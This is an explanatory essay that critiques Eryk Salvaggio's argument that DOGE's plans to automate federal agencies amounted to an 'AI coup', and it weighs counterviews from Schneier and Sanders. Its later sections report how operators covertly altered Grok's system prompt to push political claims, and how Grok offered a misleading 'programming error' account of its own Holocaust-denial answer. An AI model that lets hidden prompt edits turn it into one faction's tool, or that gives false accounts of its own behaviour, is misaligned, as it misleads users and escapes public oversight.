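# Eryk Salvaggio's "Anatomy of an AI Coup": DOGE and automating the state

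## DOGE and its AI plans in early 2025

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body, on 20 January 2025 to cut and automate the US federal government. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led it in practice for a little over four months. Twenty days after DOGE began, Eryk Salvaggio argued in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) that it was carrying out a coup by moving federal agencies' work, and the political decisions that work involves, into AI systems. Salvaggio is a media artist, designer and researcher who studies technology's effects on society and culture. In 2025 he was a visiting professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology and a fellow at Tech Policy Press, the online publication about technology and democracy that published the essay.

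When Salvaggio wrote "Anatomy of an AI Coup," several of the events he cites were less than a week old. Much of what the public knew about them came from anonymous officials and a leaked recording of a staff meeting.

### What DOGE was

Trump set up DOGE by executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Despite its name, it was not a department, which only Congress can create. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed an existing office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. Barack Obama's administration had founded that office to modernise government software. Trump placed it in the Executive Office of the President, under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff, and created within it a "temporary organization" due to close on 4 July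 2026.

The order also required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four employees within thirty days, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. The teams worked inside the agencies and advised the agency heads, while their leads coordinated with the DOGE Service at the White House. So someone newspapers described as "from DOGE" might officially work for the Treasury, and it was often hard to tell who had given them instructions.

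The order's stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and software. It did not mention AI, staff cuts or spending cuts. Its strongest clause required agency heads to give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Trump also set aside earlier executive orders and regulations that stood in the way of this access and that a president can change directly. He could not set aside statutes this way, which is why the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal information, soon came up in disputes over DOGE.

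On 3 February the White House confirmed that Musk was a "special government employee". According to CBS News, in *The White House says Elon Musk is a "special government employee"*, the category dates from 1962 and lets the government bring in outside experts for up to 130 days in any 365, under somewhat looser ethics rules than those for ordinary federal employees. Such employees still may not work on matters that affect their own finances, which was relevant to Musk because SpaceX alone had won $3 billion in federal contracts in 2023.

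Trump announced in November 2024 that Musk "will lead" DOGE, but in a sworn statement of 17 February 2025 a White House official told a court that Musk was neither its administrator nor its employee. The official said he was a senior adviser to the president with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". *Elon Musk isn't in charge of DOGE or even an employee* (Botros, 2025) quotes the law professor John Yoo, who thought the arrangement lawful and pointed out that it meant nobody could sue Musk over DOGE's actions. Jeff Hauser, who runs a watchdog group, told Botros he strongly suspected that the White House statement was inaccurate. Salvaggio, writing eight days before the court filing, gives Musk "the lead role" at DOGE. This was a fair description of public events, though the government's legal position contradicted it.

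Musk left on 30 May 2025, 130 days after the inauguration. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk may be gone but DOGE isn't done* (2025) shows Trump handing him a key in the Oval Office; within days they were feuding online. That November, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralised entity. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain 'alive and well'*, he then complained that Reuters had spliced his comments, but he did not deny the closure. In December, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still at work.

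The temporary organisation formally expired on 4 July 2026. In its closing statement, DOGE declared its formal mission over and claimed savings of $215 billion, as Fox Business reported in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress that he had no plans for a closing report, according to E&E News. Two weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) described DOGE personnel as still embedded across the government. The order allowed this because its end date applied only to the temporary organisation, not to the DOGE Service or the teams in the agencies.

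### Congress, the president and the word "coup"

Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. Congress also creates most agencies and programmes by statute. The president runs the executive branch, appoints its leaders and proposes a budget, but must carry out the laws Congress passes, including spending laws. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's ability to withhold appropriated money. The civil service, the agencies' permanent, non-partisan staff, does the daily work of judging claims, writing contracts and certifying payments. The law protects most civil servants from dismissal on political grounds. This makes them a practical check on the president, because an illegal order usually needs an official to carry it out, and that official can refuse.

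A coup is an illegal or illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group. Soldiers may remove a government, or people already in office may take powers that belong to other branches, which political scientists call a self-coup. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried out a self-coup in 1992 when he shut down Congress with the army's support. In executive aggrandisement, an elected leader gradually weakens the checks on the office, often by steps that look legal. Hungary under Viktor Orbán after 2010 is a standard example.

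The right word for DOGE's actions depended on facts that were still unsettled in February 2025. Trump had won an election and Musk worked for him, so "self-coup" describes an attempt to take over Congress's spending power better than "coup" does. If courts and Congress could still reverse what DOGE was doing, "executive aggrandisement" might be more accurate still. Salvaggio writes of a "political coup" and does not distinguish between these terms. He was not the first to call DOGE's actions a coup, as the historian Timothy Snyder and others were doing so that same week, but he put AI at the centre of the charge.

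### The Treasury and USAID

Salvaggio writes that DOGE had already "attempted to take over" the Treasury's computer system for distributing funds and "effectively disbanded" USAID, the US Agency for International Development, which delivers humanitarian aid abroad.

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 90 per cent of federal payments, more than 1.2 billion transactions a year, including Social Security pensions and Medicare health payments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the process in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). An agency decides whom to pay and certifies the payment, the bureau processes it, and the Federal Reserve moves the money. Anyone who controlled the bureau's systems could in principle stop a payment that Congress had funded and an agency had approved.

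The first reports that DOGE had access to the Treasury's payment systems came at the end of January. Hussein (2025), in *Elon Musk's DOGE gains access to sensitive Treasury data*, cited two anonymous sources. David Lebryk, the Treasury's acting deputy secretary and an official there for over thirty years, had just resigned, reportedly after DOGE asked for access to sensitive data. His farewell letter to staff did not mention the request. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the finance committee, wrote to the Treasury secretary that Musk's associates might intend to withhold payments illegally. Musk replied on X, without offering proof, that the Treasury had told its payment officers to approve every payment, even those to known terrorist groups.

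On 4 February the Treasury tried to reassure Congress in a letter, which Fox Business quoted in *Treasury Department says DOGE will have 'read only' access to payment systems*. The letter described a review under Tom Krause, a software executive working at the Treasury as a special government employee. According to the Treasury, Krause's staff could view the payment data but not change it, and the review had not delayed any Social Security or Medicare payments.

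That account looked incomplete two days later, when two people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that DOGE had sought the access to stop money flowing to USAID (Hussein 2025, *DOGE was given the job of stopping Treasury payments to USAID*). The same day, a federal judge limited DOGE's read-only access to Krause and one subordinate, who had already left the Treasury. On 8 February, the day before Salvaggio's essay appeared, a judge temporarily halted DOGE's access to taxpayer information at the Treasury, citing the risk of disclosure and hacking, according to GZERO Media.

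"Attempted to take over" is thus stronger than the reporting of the time. The sources described people seeking access, and seeking it in order to cut off one agency, which is serious enough if Congress has funded that agency. They did not describe DOGE controlling the system or trying to run it. (GAO auditors later found that the bureau had, by mistake, briefly given one DOGE employee the power to change data in one system, and they found no sign of any changes.)

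Salvaggio's account of USAID is better supported. Trump froze the agency's funding on his first day in office, and the freeze and the stop-work orders that followed shut most of its programmes, in more than 100 countries. Hussein wrote of DOGE dismantling much of the agency, and Musk boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". The freeze was nominally a pause of about ninety days, but aid workers were already warning that the damage would require extensive rebuilding. Trump made the decision to freeze the money himself and announced it openly.

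Neither of Hussein's reports mentions AI. The best evidence in February 2025 that DOGE was cutting into Congress's power of the purse consisted of ordinary events: a presidential order, a request for system access, and a resignation. Salvaggio had to look elsewhere for evidence about AI, mainly to the General Services Administration.

### Language models and Shedd's plan

The AI in question was mostly large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of writing. Developers usually train the model further on examples of useful answers so that it follows instructions. When someone types a question, the model builds its reply a fragment of a word at a time, each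 fragment depending on everything before it. The replies can be accurate and useful, but prediction alone does not check them against the facts, so they can also be fluent and false.

A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that steers how a chatbot answers. The chatbot's operator writes it, and the software places it at the start of each conversation. An agency could use one to restrict a chatbot to drafting letters or to make it describe a policy in approved terms. The operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and users may never learn of the change. This is part of why Salvaggio worries about who would control an automated agency.

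The General Services Administration (GSA) has about 12,000 employees. It manages federal buildings and vehicles and helps other agencies with purchasing, so a tool that starts there can spread to them. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, had taken charge of its Technology Transformation Services, which builds software for the rest of the government. He laid out his plans at a staff meeting in early February, and 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* quotes a recording of it at length.

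Shedd wanted to make "AI coding agents", programs that write software, available to all agencies, and to put government contracts in a central place where his staff could analyse them. He also wanted Login.gov, the service through which people sign in to government websites, to use data from agencies such as Social Security to confirm identities and detect fraud. He tied these plans to the coming job cuts. He told staff that many programmes would still need to exist as the government shrank, which he called a "huge opportunity for technology and automation to come in full force".

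That remark is the strongest evidence Salvaggio had, because the official in charge was presenting staff cuts and automation as parts of one plan. But in the passages that 404 Media quotes, Shedd does not propose that AI decide who receives a benefit or how an agency spends its budget. The closest he comes is proposing that AI analyze contracts.

Salvaggio also conflates two of Shedd's ideas. He writes that Shedd wanted a "centralized data repository" for analysing contracts, and calls this legally dubious on privacy grounds. On the recording, the legal objection was to a different proposal, which would link Login.gov to Social Security records. An employee called that "an illegal task", since the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent. Shedd answered that users would give consent, and that the team should push forward even if it might hit a roadblock.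 A database of contracts raises fewer privacy problems than that link. One employee told 404 Media that AI-written code could bring security holes into government systems, and that training AI on federal contracts was troubling when Musk's companies held billions of dollars' worth of them.

Salvaggio attaches the phrase "AI-first strategy" to Musk, but GZERO Media used it for Shedd's programme at GSA. The programme's main product was to be GSAi, a chatbot for the agency's staff. Wired broke that story on 6 February, and SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly seeking to develop 'GSAi' government chatbot* (2025) summarised it the next day. GSAi was meant to make staff more productive and to analyse contracts. GSA had talked to Google about using its Gemini chatbot, found that it did not meet the project's needs, and decided to build its own. Shedd told staff that the work was "not new at all" and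 had begun before he and his colleagues arrived; they added speed and the idea of building the whole system in-house. Existing rules still applied to some of the work. GSA's technology team first approved Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool, then reversed its decision and opened a review because Cursor's maker had no near-term plans to seek the government's security authorisation.

SiliconANGLE also relayed a Washington Post report that Salvaggio does not mention, though it would have supported his argument. DOGE was already using AI to go through the Education Department's internal documents, focusing on contracts and other financial records, and reportedly planned to "replicate this process across many departments and agencies".

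GSAi launched in March and was more modest than its promoters or critics had suggested. Fortune (2025), citing Wired, reported that about 150 GSA workers had tried it in a February pilot and that DOGE then extended it to around 1,500. An official told FedScoop, in *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, that the tool was not for making official agency decisions and had no connection to GSA's internal knowledge bases. The official also said the agency was measuring the tool's success by how many people used it, not by hours or workers saved. It ran on models from several companies, including Anthropic and Meta. GSA said it built the tool in-house for security, since commercial chatbots might not meet government privacy requirements. By the launch, GSA had eliminated 18F, a team of government software developers within Shedd's group, and had cut back the rest of the group. GSA hoped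 to offer the chatbot to other agencies soon, and DOGE, according to Wired, still wanted to use it eventually to analyse contracts and procurement.

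## How Salvaggio argues that automation can be a coup

Salvaggio begins by calling AI "a technology for manufacturing" excuses. He argues that an official who wants to abolish a workforce or a regulator would normally have to explain why, but can say "AI can do it" instead. People then start discussing how the AI would work, and nobody has to defend the decision itself.

Salvaggio thinks people fall for this because of what he calls the productivity myth, the idea that anything people spend time on is fit for automation. He had described the myth six months earlier in *Challenging The Myths of Generative AI* (2024), using the example of someone who thinks the point of writing is to fill a page and forgets the thinking that went into it. In the coup essay he applies this to government. A machine might produce services, information and decisions similar to an agency's, but in a democracy people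 are supposed to reach those decisions through debate, deliberation and consensus, which the machine skips. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* makes a related argument, that writers preoccupied with human-level AI mistake bureaucracy for centralised coordination.

Salvaggio's argument applies much better to some government work than to other work. Deciding which research deserves a grant takes a lot of deliberation, but checking a pension payment against a record takes little, because Congress settled the rule when it passed the law. Salvaggio does not separate the two, so he treats automating paperwork as more like automating political choices than it is.

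Salvaggio calls it political offloading when people use "the false authority of machine analytics" to settle a dispute they would otherwise have to win by persuasion. Suppose a president wants to end an aid programme that Congress has funded. To do so lawfully, the president must persuade Congress to repeal it. If a model labels the programme wasteful and officials stop the payments as a result, the president gets the same outcome without a vote.

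### From a plausible chatbot to a captured agency

Salvaggio says the AI doesn't have to govern well for the coup to work, as long as it seems like a plausible rival to human judgement until the agency's leaders have removed the staff. Those employees believe in the agency's mission, and they take their knowledge of how it works with them when they leave. The institution is then "no longer itself", and Trump and Musk can use it for any purpose they write into the chatbot's system prompt.

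Salvaggio expects the automated system to fail, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". An agency that has dismissed the staff who could do the work by hand must turn to whoever understands the software. Failure would also move work to private contractors faster, and he names ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's product for government, as a system ready to take over. In his account, the technology companies avoid a political debate they would probably lose and create "a nationwide IT crisis that they alone can fix".

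This sequence leaves out a step between changing a chatbot's system prompt and redirecting an agency. The prompt changes what the chatbot writes, but someone must also connect the chatbot to payments or case files, or the remaining staff must follow its output. GSAi, for one, was not meant for official decisions, so someone would still have had to link its output to the agency's actions, and Salvaggio does not describe how.

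### Universities and the grant keywords

While this happens inside the agencies, Salvaggio expects the administration to weaken the outsiders best able to criticise it. He cites Trump's 2023 campaign promise to create an online university free of "wokeness", funded by taxing, fining and suing private universities with large endowments. He also cites the reported use of keywords to reject research grants that touch on diversity. The keywords included "bias" and "underrepresented", which researchers need when they study how algorithms treat minorities. With less money, universities would lose scientists to company laboratories, leaving fewer independent researchers to examine the companies' systems.

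The keyword list was real, but it selected grants for people to review, which is not how Salvaggio describes it. According to NPR (2025), the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, was searching tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of terms, some of them taken from a report by Senator Ted Cruz. The search initially flagged about a fifth of the grants. Two staff members then reviewed each flagged grant independently and entered their judgements in a spreadsheet, according to Scientific American's *Inside the NSF's Effort to Scour Research Grants for Violations of Trump's Orders*. Staff had instructions in an internal document to flag a word only where the context concerned diversity, according to a Washington Post report cited in Daily Trojan's *NSF flags DEI-related terms in research projects*. In early February, the agency was still saying it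 could not stop payments on active awards solely because they might conflict with Trump's orders.

His fear about the outcome was still reasonable. By late April the NSF had cancelled more than 400 active awards, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). One researcher suspected that she or he lost a grant because its abstract contained the word "misinformation". NPR also noted that Congress has required the NSF since 1997 to consider how its grants will broaden participation in science, so the presidential order behind the review conflicted with a statute. The review, which used a word search, is therefore better evidence of the executive overriding Congress than anything Salvaggio cites about chatbots.

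### The bomb, the crisis and DeepSeek

Salvaggio draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner to explain why a free society might accept rigid control of AI. Winner argued that the atomic bomb is so lethal that it needs a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command, whatever kind of state owns it. He warned that democracies must work to stop this kind of control from spreading into the rest of political life. Salvaggio adds that if people merely believe a technology is as dangerous as the bomb, they may accept the same rigidity around it. He then asks what happens when such a technology is a system that makes government decisions.

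The analogy to the bomb is a poor fit, because Winner called the bomb a special case and thought many other technologies were flexible enough for people to arrange them to concentrate power or spread it. Nothing about a chatbot requires a strict chain of command. Winner also held that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is first introduced, and lose that freedom as they invest money and form habits around their first choice. This point fits Salvaggio's argument much better, since he argues that agencies will find automated infrastructure slow and difficult to remove.

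Salvaggio thinks that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others have already primed the public by warning that AI could destroy humanity. He argues that years of lobbying about this "existential risk" have persuaded legislators in both parties that AI is a security threat that only Silicon Valley's technical elite can control, so the same elite would benefit from any disaster. But a legislator who believes that AI could kill everyone has at least as good a reason to take it away from the companies. Salvaggio also doesn't cite any official who used existential risk to justify DOGE's plans. The lines he quotes from Trump's executive order on AI are about removing barriers to innovation, which suggests that the administration doesn't see AI as a weapon.

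Salvaggio predicts a disaster that would begin with bad code or bad text. A team in a hurry might deploy AI-written software whose security depends on something an adversary has already compromised, exposing government data. He considers this perhaps the best case. In a worse case, a model generates a false claim about sensitive data, other automated systems act on it, and people die.

Salvaggio expects politicians to respond to a domestic AI failure by declaring their support for American AI companies and spending more on the technology that caused it. He points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheaper and more efficient language model had drawn wide attention in the weeks before he wrote. Politicians of both parties reacted to it by declaring their support for American AI companies. The comparison is suggestive at most, because DeepSeek was a foreign competitor, and a fatal error at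 an American agency would give politicians someone at home to blame.

### When the coup would be complete

Salvaggio writes that the "first sign that the AI coup is complete" would be the seizure of Congress's oversight of spending and statutory programmes, and its transfer to an automated system. Engineers would then decide how to redirect Congress's appropriations towards the president's goals. If members of Congress asked how the system reached its results, officials could cite security or commercial secrecy, or say that neural networks are "black boxes" that nobody can explain.

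Trump's freeze on USAID's funding cut into Congress's control of spending, and critics can reasonably call it a self-coup or an illegal impoundment. To call it an AI coup by Salvaggio's standard, they would also have to show that an automated system took over the choices that Congress had made.

Salvaggio does not think this outcome is inevitable. The plan assumes "a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, and a do-nothing Congress", and it depends on speed because its backers could not win public consent for it. He warns opponents that anyone who defends government services and jobs against "efficiency" will appear to be defending waste. He also advises against arguing over what particular systems can and cannot do, since the companies will always promise that the next one will be better. He says opponents should instead argue that no computer system ought to replace the voice of voters,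 and should ask who controls the machines.

Salvaggio's advice to avoid arguing from the technical limits of AI is sensible, but he bases his own prediction of a crisis on those limits.

### Merged data and the Privacy Act

A month later, in *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (2025), Salvaggio argued that DOGE was combining personal records that Congress had deliberately kept apart. He referred to the HEW Advisory Committee, which advised Caspar Weinberger, Richard Nixon's secretary of health, education and welfare, on computerised records. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), helped shape the Privacy Act of 1974.

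Salvaggio reads two of the committee's warnings as descriptions of 2025. One was about dragnets, in which officials screen a whole population to find a few people with certain characteristics. The other was about people with permission to see data using it for purposes nobody approved. He connects this with a declaration by Tiffany Flick, a retired Social Security official, who said that a DOGE employee had demanded remote access to the agency's data while living and working at another agency's offices among other DOGE staff. In the 1970s the committee was partly reassured that nobody had the technical means to assemble a dossier on anyone at will, but Salvaggio thinks that protection is gone.

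He also disputes the official reason for collecting the data, which was to find fraud. House Speaker Mike Johnson had praised Musk's "algorithms crawling through the data" of Social Security. Salvaggio replies that a statistical anomaly is only the start of a fraud investigation, and that someone must then read the agreements and check the receipts. DOGE's published savings also raised doubts, since it had listed an $8 million contract at $8 billion.

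Salvaggio overstates one technical point when he writes that a model trained on several agencies' data is by definition a single government database. A language model stores patterns from its training text and may reproduce some passages, but it is an unreliable way to look up one person's tax return. An ordinary database that links records by Social Security number would do that far better, without AI. The surveillance danger he describes comes mainly from linking the records, and a language model adds to it chiefly by letting officials search and summarise the results with little effort.

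The courts wanted evidence of harm, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had just found that an increased risk of a data breach was not enough for a preliminary injunction against DOGE's team at the Treasury. Salvaggio accepts that the law cannot act on abuses that have not happened, but argues that the mere existence of such a system may frighten people out of speaking freely.

### Blame and the Grok incidents

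By June, after Musk had left, Salvaggio was putting less weight on the technology. In *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'* (2025), he writes that AI matters less as a technology than as "spectacle and excuse", and calls language models "pretext generators". He now argues that DOGE's purpose was to create conditions in which officials could get controversial results and blame them on some kind of error.

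Salvaggio gives two examples from government. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report with invented citations of the sort language models produce, and officials dismissed them as "formatting errors". The administration deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia through what it called an "administrative error", then said it had no authority to correct it. Both are troubling, but officials didn't blame AI in either case, and governments could already plead clerical error before chatbots existed. In the first case officials avoided mentioning AI, and nothing in Salvaggio's account of the second involves it.

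His evidence about system prompts is much better. It comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to bypass its review process and dictate an answer on a political topic. The company promised new checks and published Grok's system prompts. Soon afterwards Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

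Salvaggio writes that xAI blamed the Holocaust answer on a "programming error". The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) attributes the phrase to Grok itself, so his description of a language model as a generator of pretexts was literally true in this case. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is not good evidence of what went wrong.

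He concludes that whoever controls a model can change its prompt at any time, and that outsiders learn of the change only if they notice its effects or the company admits it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two other incidents that support this. In February, someone at xAI told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. In July, the company instructed it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, shortly before Grok praised Hitler. The July instruction was public and nobody called it unauthorised, so publishing prompts had not prevented the problem.

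Users noticed the May change to Grok because it was clumsy. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, cited by The Independent, thought the employee had meant to steer only answers about South Africa and had botched the wording. If the edit had worked as intended, far fewer people would have noticed. Grok was also answering in public on a social network, whereas an agency's internal chatbot might have a few thousand users, all of them worried about their jobs.

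Salvaggio changes his mind about who would hold this power. In February he described Trump and Musk as writing the prompts, but in June he worries about the companies that supply the models. The distinction made little practical difference while Musk was running both DOGE and xAI. But an agency can write its own prompts for a model it buys, and it can buy from several suppliers. A president taking control of the agencies is therefore a different threat from a company taking control of the software he uses, and the president and the company may well be opposed to each other.

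### Which steps need the AI to be bad

Much of the February essay assumes AI does not work. Salvaggio calls it a "delusion" that systems built on word prediction can draw meaningful inferences about the world, and says failure is "inevitable" because no current system is suited to governing. The first claim was already doubtful when he made it, and progress in AI since then has made it untenable. This raises the question of how much of his argument would hold if the AI worked well.

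| Step | If the AI works badly | If the AI works well |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can do it" displaces the question of whether to cut | Works as a bluff | Works better, because it is true |
| Staff leave and their knowledge goes with them | The agency can no longer do its job | The job gets done, but fewer people can question or refuse an order |
| The author of the prompt redirects the agency | The system follows orders erratically | The system follows orders reliably |
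| Failure makes the builders indispensable | Holds | Falls away, though the agency may still depend on its supplier |
| An AI error causes a national crisis | Likely | Much less likely |
| Congress's spending choices pass to the system | Congress loses authority | Congress loses the same authority |

Only the fourth and fifth rows depend on the AI being bad, and the essay offers the least evidence for them. The third row depends on the AI working well enough to carry out a president's wishes, and a system too poor to run an agency may also be too poor for that. Salvaggio could answer that some wishes require very little skill. For example, rejecting most disability claims takes almost no judgement, unlike deciding which ones are genuine.

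*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, published on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, gives a reason to worry that doesn't depend on the AI failing. Its concern is discretion, the judgement every official can use when applying a rule. Today many thousands of people share that discretion, and career civil servants usually outlast presidents. A few AI companies could replace this shared judgement with a model whose leanings they can alter invisibly, and those companies are open to political pressure and keen to please politicians. Other writers use the term "singular loyalty" for the extreme case, an AI workforce that obeys one leader above the law. This danger grows as AI improves, and Salvaggio's advice to ask who controls the machine fits it better than his predictions of collapse do.

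### Pretext or decision-maker

In March, Salvaggio calls AI "a puppet" that people use as cover while they do "precisely what they want". Yet he also fears a government in which automated systems make the decisions, and in June he warns that a model's arbitrary errors could determine "the fate of citizens". These descriptions seem to conflict, because if officials have already made up their minds, it is hard to see what remains for the AI to decide.

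An AI system can give officials an excuse for their own decisions while making other decisions itself. A minister might order an agency to cut its disability rolls by a fifth and leave a model to select the people. The minister has decided the policy but can blame the model when individual cases are cruel, and the model really has selected one claimant over another, perhaps for reasons nobody intended. AI can also be the excuse for dismissing staff first and do their work later.

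Each role needs its own evidence. To show that AI was a pretext, a critic needs evidence that officials cited it to justify something they already wanted. Shedd's remarks about automation in a shrinking government come close. To show that AI was making decisions, the critic has to find outputs that took effect without serious human review. Salvaggio sometimes moves from one claim to the other. In March he writes that DOGE would use a language model on federal employees' weekly reports to determine who kept their jobs. By June he cites a report that it had used Meta's Llama 2 model to "review and classify" those emails, which could mean anything from sorting them into folders to listing people to fire.

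The pretext theory also creates a problem for Salvaggio's argument. If Trump and Musk would have made the same cuts without AI, then they gained a better story and perhaps more speed from it, but little extra power. USAID is a difficult case for him because Trump didn't need a machine to recommend the freeze.

### Intent

Introducing the February essay in his newsletter, Salvaggio wrote that the plans were "not at all about efficiency" but about centralising power in a small technical elite. The essay says that this elite "must know" its systems are unsuitable. Salvaggio infers this from the systems' flaws and from who would gain if they failed. He cites no message, document or witness showing that anyone at DOGE expected or wanted failure. Shedd's recorded enthusiasm fits the simpler explanation that he believed the tools would work.

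Salvaggio recognises that accountability does not require a secret plan when he says that deploying an unsuitable system is a human decision for which people should answer. Recklessness would be enough to hold them accountable. In March he goes further, writing that "no coordinated conspiracy needs to exist" for the surveillance system to merit concern, because its presence is a concern in itself. This is a stronger position than his February one because critics can defend it without proving what anyone intended.

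Salvaggio's remark that no conspiracy is needed also fits poorly with the word "coup". Officials can build a dangerous system through haste, ambition and a series of separate decisions, and the next president can abuse it, but a seizure of power normally involves people trying to seize it. Salvaggio was writing about surveillance, so he may not have meant the remark to cover his whole argument. In June he returned to intent, calling the Abrego Garcia case "an intentional weaponization of error". His evidence is that the administration admitted the mistake and proudly refused to undo it. That shows officials chose to keep the result of an error, but not that they planned the error or that AI was involved.

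## Other views of AI in government and of AI-enabled coups

Most published responses to Salvaggio's essay either praised or reposted it. The journalist Gil Duran called it a "must-read essay" and a "devastating analysis" in *Silicon Valley's Playbook and the AI Coup*, published in The Nerd Reich, his newsletter about Silicon Valley politics. A legal research blog and an Italian mailing list reposted the essay's opening. There seems to be no published rebuttal that names the essay. The more useful disagreements come from people writing independently about DOGE, government AI or coups.

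Salvaggio mostly describes AI as an excuse, but Duran went further and wrote that Musk was using it "as a weapon of mass destruction" against the government. Duran also paired the essay with his own work on a writer admired by the investor Peter Thiel, who in 2022 had imagined a second Trump administration in which a "CEO" would run the federal government. That scenario shows that the idea was in circulation, but not that DOGE was following it, so it doesn't supply the evidence of intent that Salvaggio lacks. Duran himself says only that chatbots would "perhaps" replace the dismissed staff.

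### The case for presidential control

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory take this to mean that the president controls everything the executive branch does, so an unelected official who stalls a lawful instruction is overruling the voters. Salvaggio praises civil servants as people who "embody the institution's values and mission". A defender of DOGE would object that nobody voted for those values and that an election cannot remove the people who hold them.

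Automation is supposed to reduce both waste and resistance. Shedd told his staff at GSA that demand for technical services would "go through the roof" as the government shrank. If software can keep a programme running with half the staff, the president can cut the payroll and still carry out what Congress has ordered. Automation is also supposed to reduce resistance because a model has no career to protect and, if its makers have built it well, doesn't favour a party. Trump's order on AI asked for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

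The federal government was already automating work before DOGE, and few people called it a coup. The Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development across the federal government, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges*. The emergency agency FEMA was using AI to help assess damage after disasters, and the agency that runs Medicare was using it to look for fraudulent bills.

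Salvaggio places democratic authority in Congress and the slow work of reaching agreement, while the defenders place it in the election of a president. Their case is strong where the law leaves a choice to the president, such as how GSA organises its software teams or which chatbot its staff use. It is much weaker on spending, because control over the officials who make payments does not obviously include a right to withhold money that Congress has told them to pay. Vought, the White House budget director, disputes this and considers the Impoundment Control Act unconstitutional, but that argument is about presidential power and does not depend on AI.

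DOGE also fitted the theory badly. Under the theory, one elected person is in charge so that voters know whom to blame. Yet the White House told a court that Elon Musk, whom Trump had publicly put in charge of DOGE, had no authority to make decisions, and for months outsiders could not tell who did.

### The civil service as ballast

*AI and Civil Service Purges*, by Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, first appeared in The Atlantic as *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* on 10 February 2025, the day after Salvaggio's essay was published. Schneier and Sanders point out that a new president's orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do. Because there are so many public servants, and they stay when presidents leave, they keep the government from changing course suddenly.

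Schneier and Sanders make a stronger case for the civil service than Salvaggio does. He values officials for their knowledge and their commitment to the mission, so a critic can reply that some of them have little of either. Schneier and Sanders say their point holds whether one regards civil servants as inspiring, boring or part of a "deep state". Even a mediocre official slows an abrupt change of direction by being one of many people a president has to persuade.

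AI would remove that friction. Schneier and Sanders imagine a president redirecting a welfare programme to favour one group with a single change of prompt, or telling an immigration agency's system whom to investigate first. A regulator's system could be directed towards or away from a company on a whim. They suggest that Trump's purge might be the last time a president needs to replace people to change what the government does, and that future leaders "may do so at the press of a button".

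Salvaggio attributes the harm largely to a system that fails and leaves the country dependent on its builders. Schneier and Sanders worry instead about a system that follows instructions, and they expect the next president to inherit it. They admit that it could also let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes much faster.

The button is an exaggeration for any current government. Federal agencies run many separate systems under different statutes, and people who lose a benefit can go to court. A prompt may even help them there, because it is text that a judge can order the agency to produce, while thousands of officials who quietly become stricter leave little trace. But someone must first suspect that the instruction exists.

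By September 2025, people were getting more of the blame on Schneier's website. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* blames DOGE's problems on "the aims of the people behind" the machines and argues that a different administration could use the same technology well. A better DOGE could have offered translation throughout government services and used AI for preliminary reviews of documents in Social security disability claims, where some 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting. It could also have publicly disclosed details of the thousands of AI uses that American agencies were exploring, as Canada already requires for its own government's use of AI.

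Schneier and Salvaggio disagree here. Salvaggio writes that AI achieves efficiency "by eradicating services", which leaves little room for a good use of AI in government. The September essay treats such hostility as a political mistake. It cites surveys suggesting that the American left had become more resistant to AI than the right, and warns that refusing a powerful technology because unpleasant companies sell it amounts to "unilateral disarmament".

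The September essay is right about the disability backlog, but it is hard to reconcile with the February one. If AI concentrates power at the top, a decent administration that automates its agencies passes that power on to its successor. Better leaders do not solve this, and the September essay says Trump had already swept aside its other remedies, transparency and independent inspectors. The two essays are consistent only if AI assists officials without replacing them, as it does in most of the uses the September essay recommends. For example, software that prepares disability files for examiners shortens the queue but leaves the examiners in place to object if they are ordered to reject everyone.

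### Whom officials should answer to

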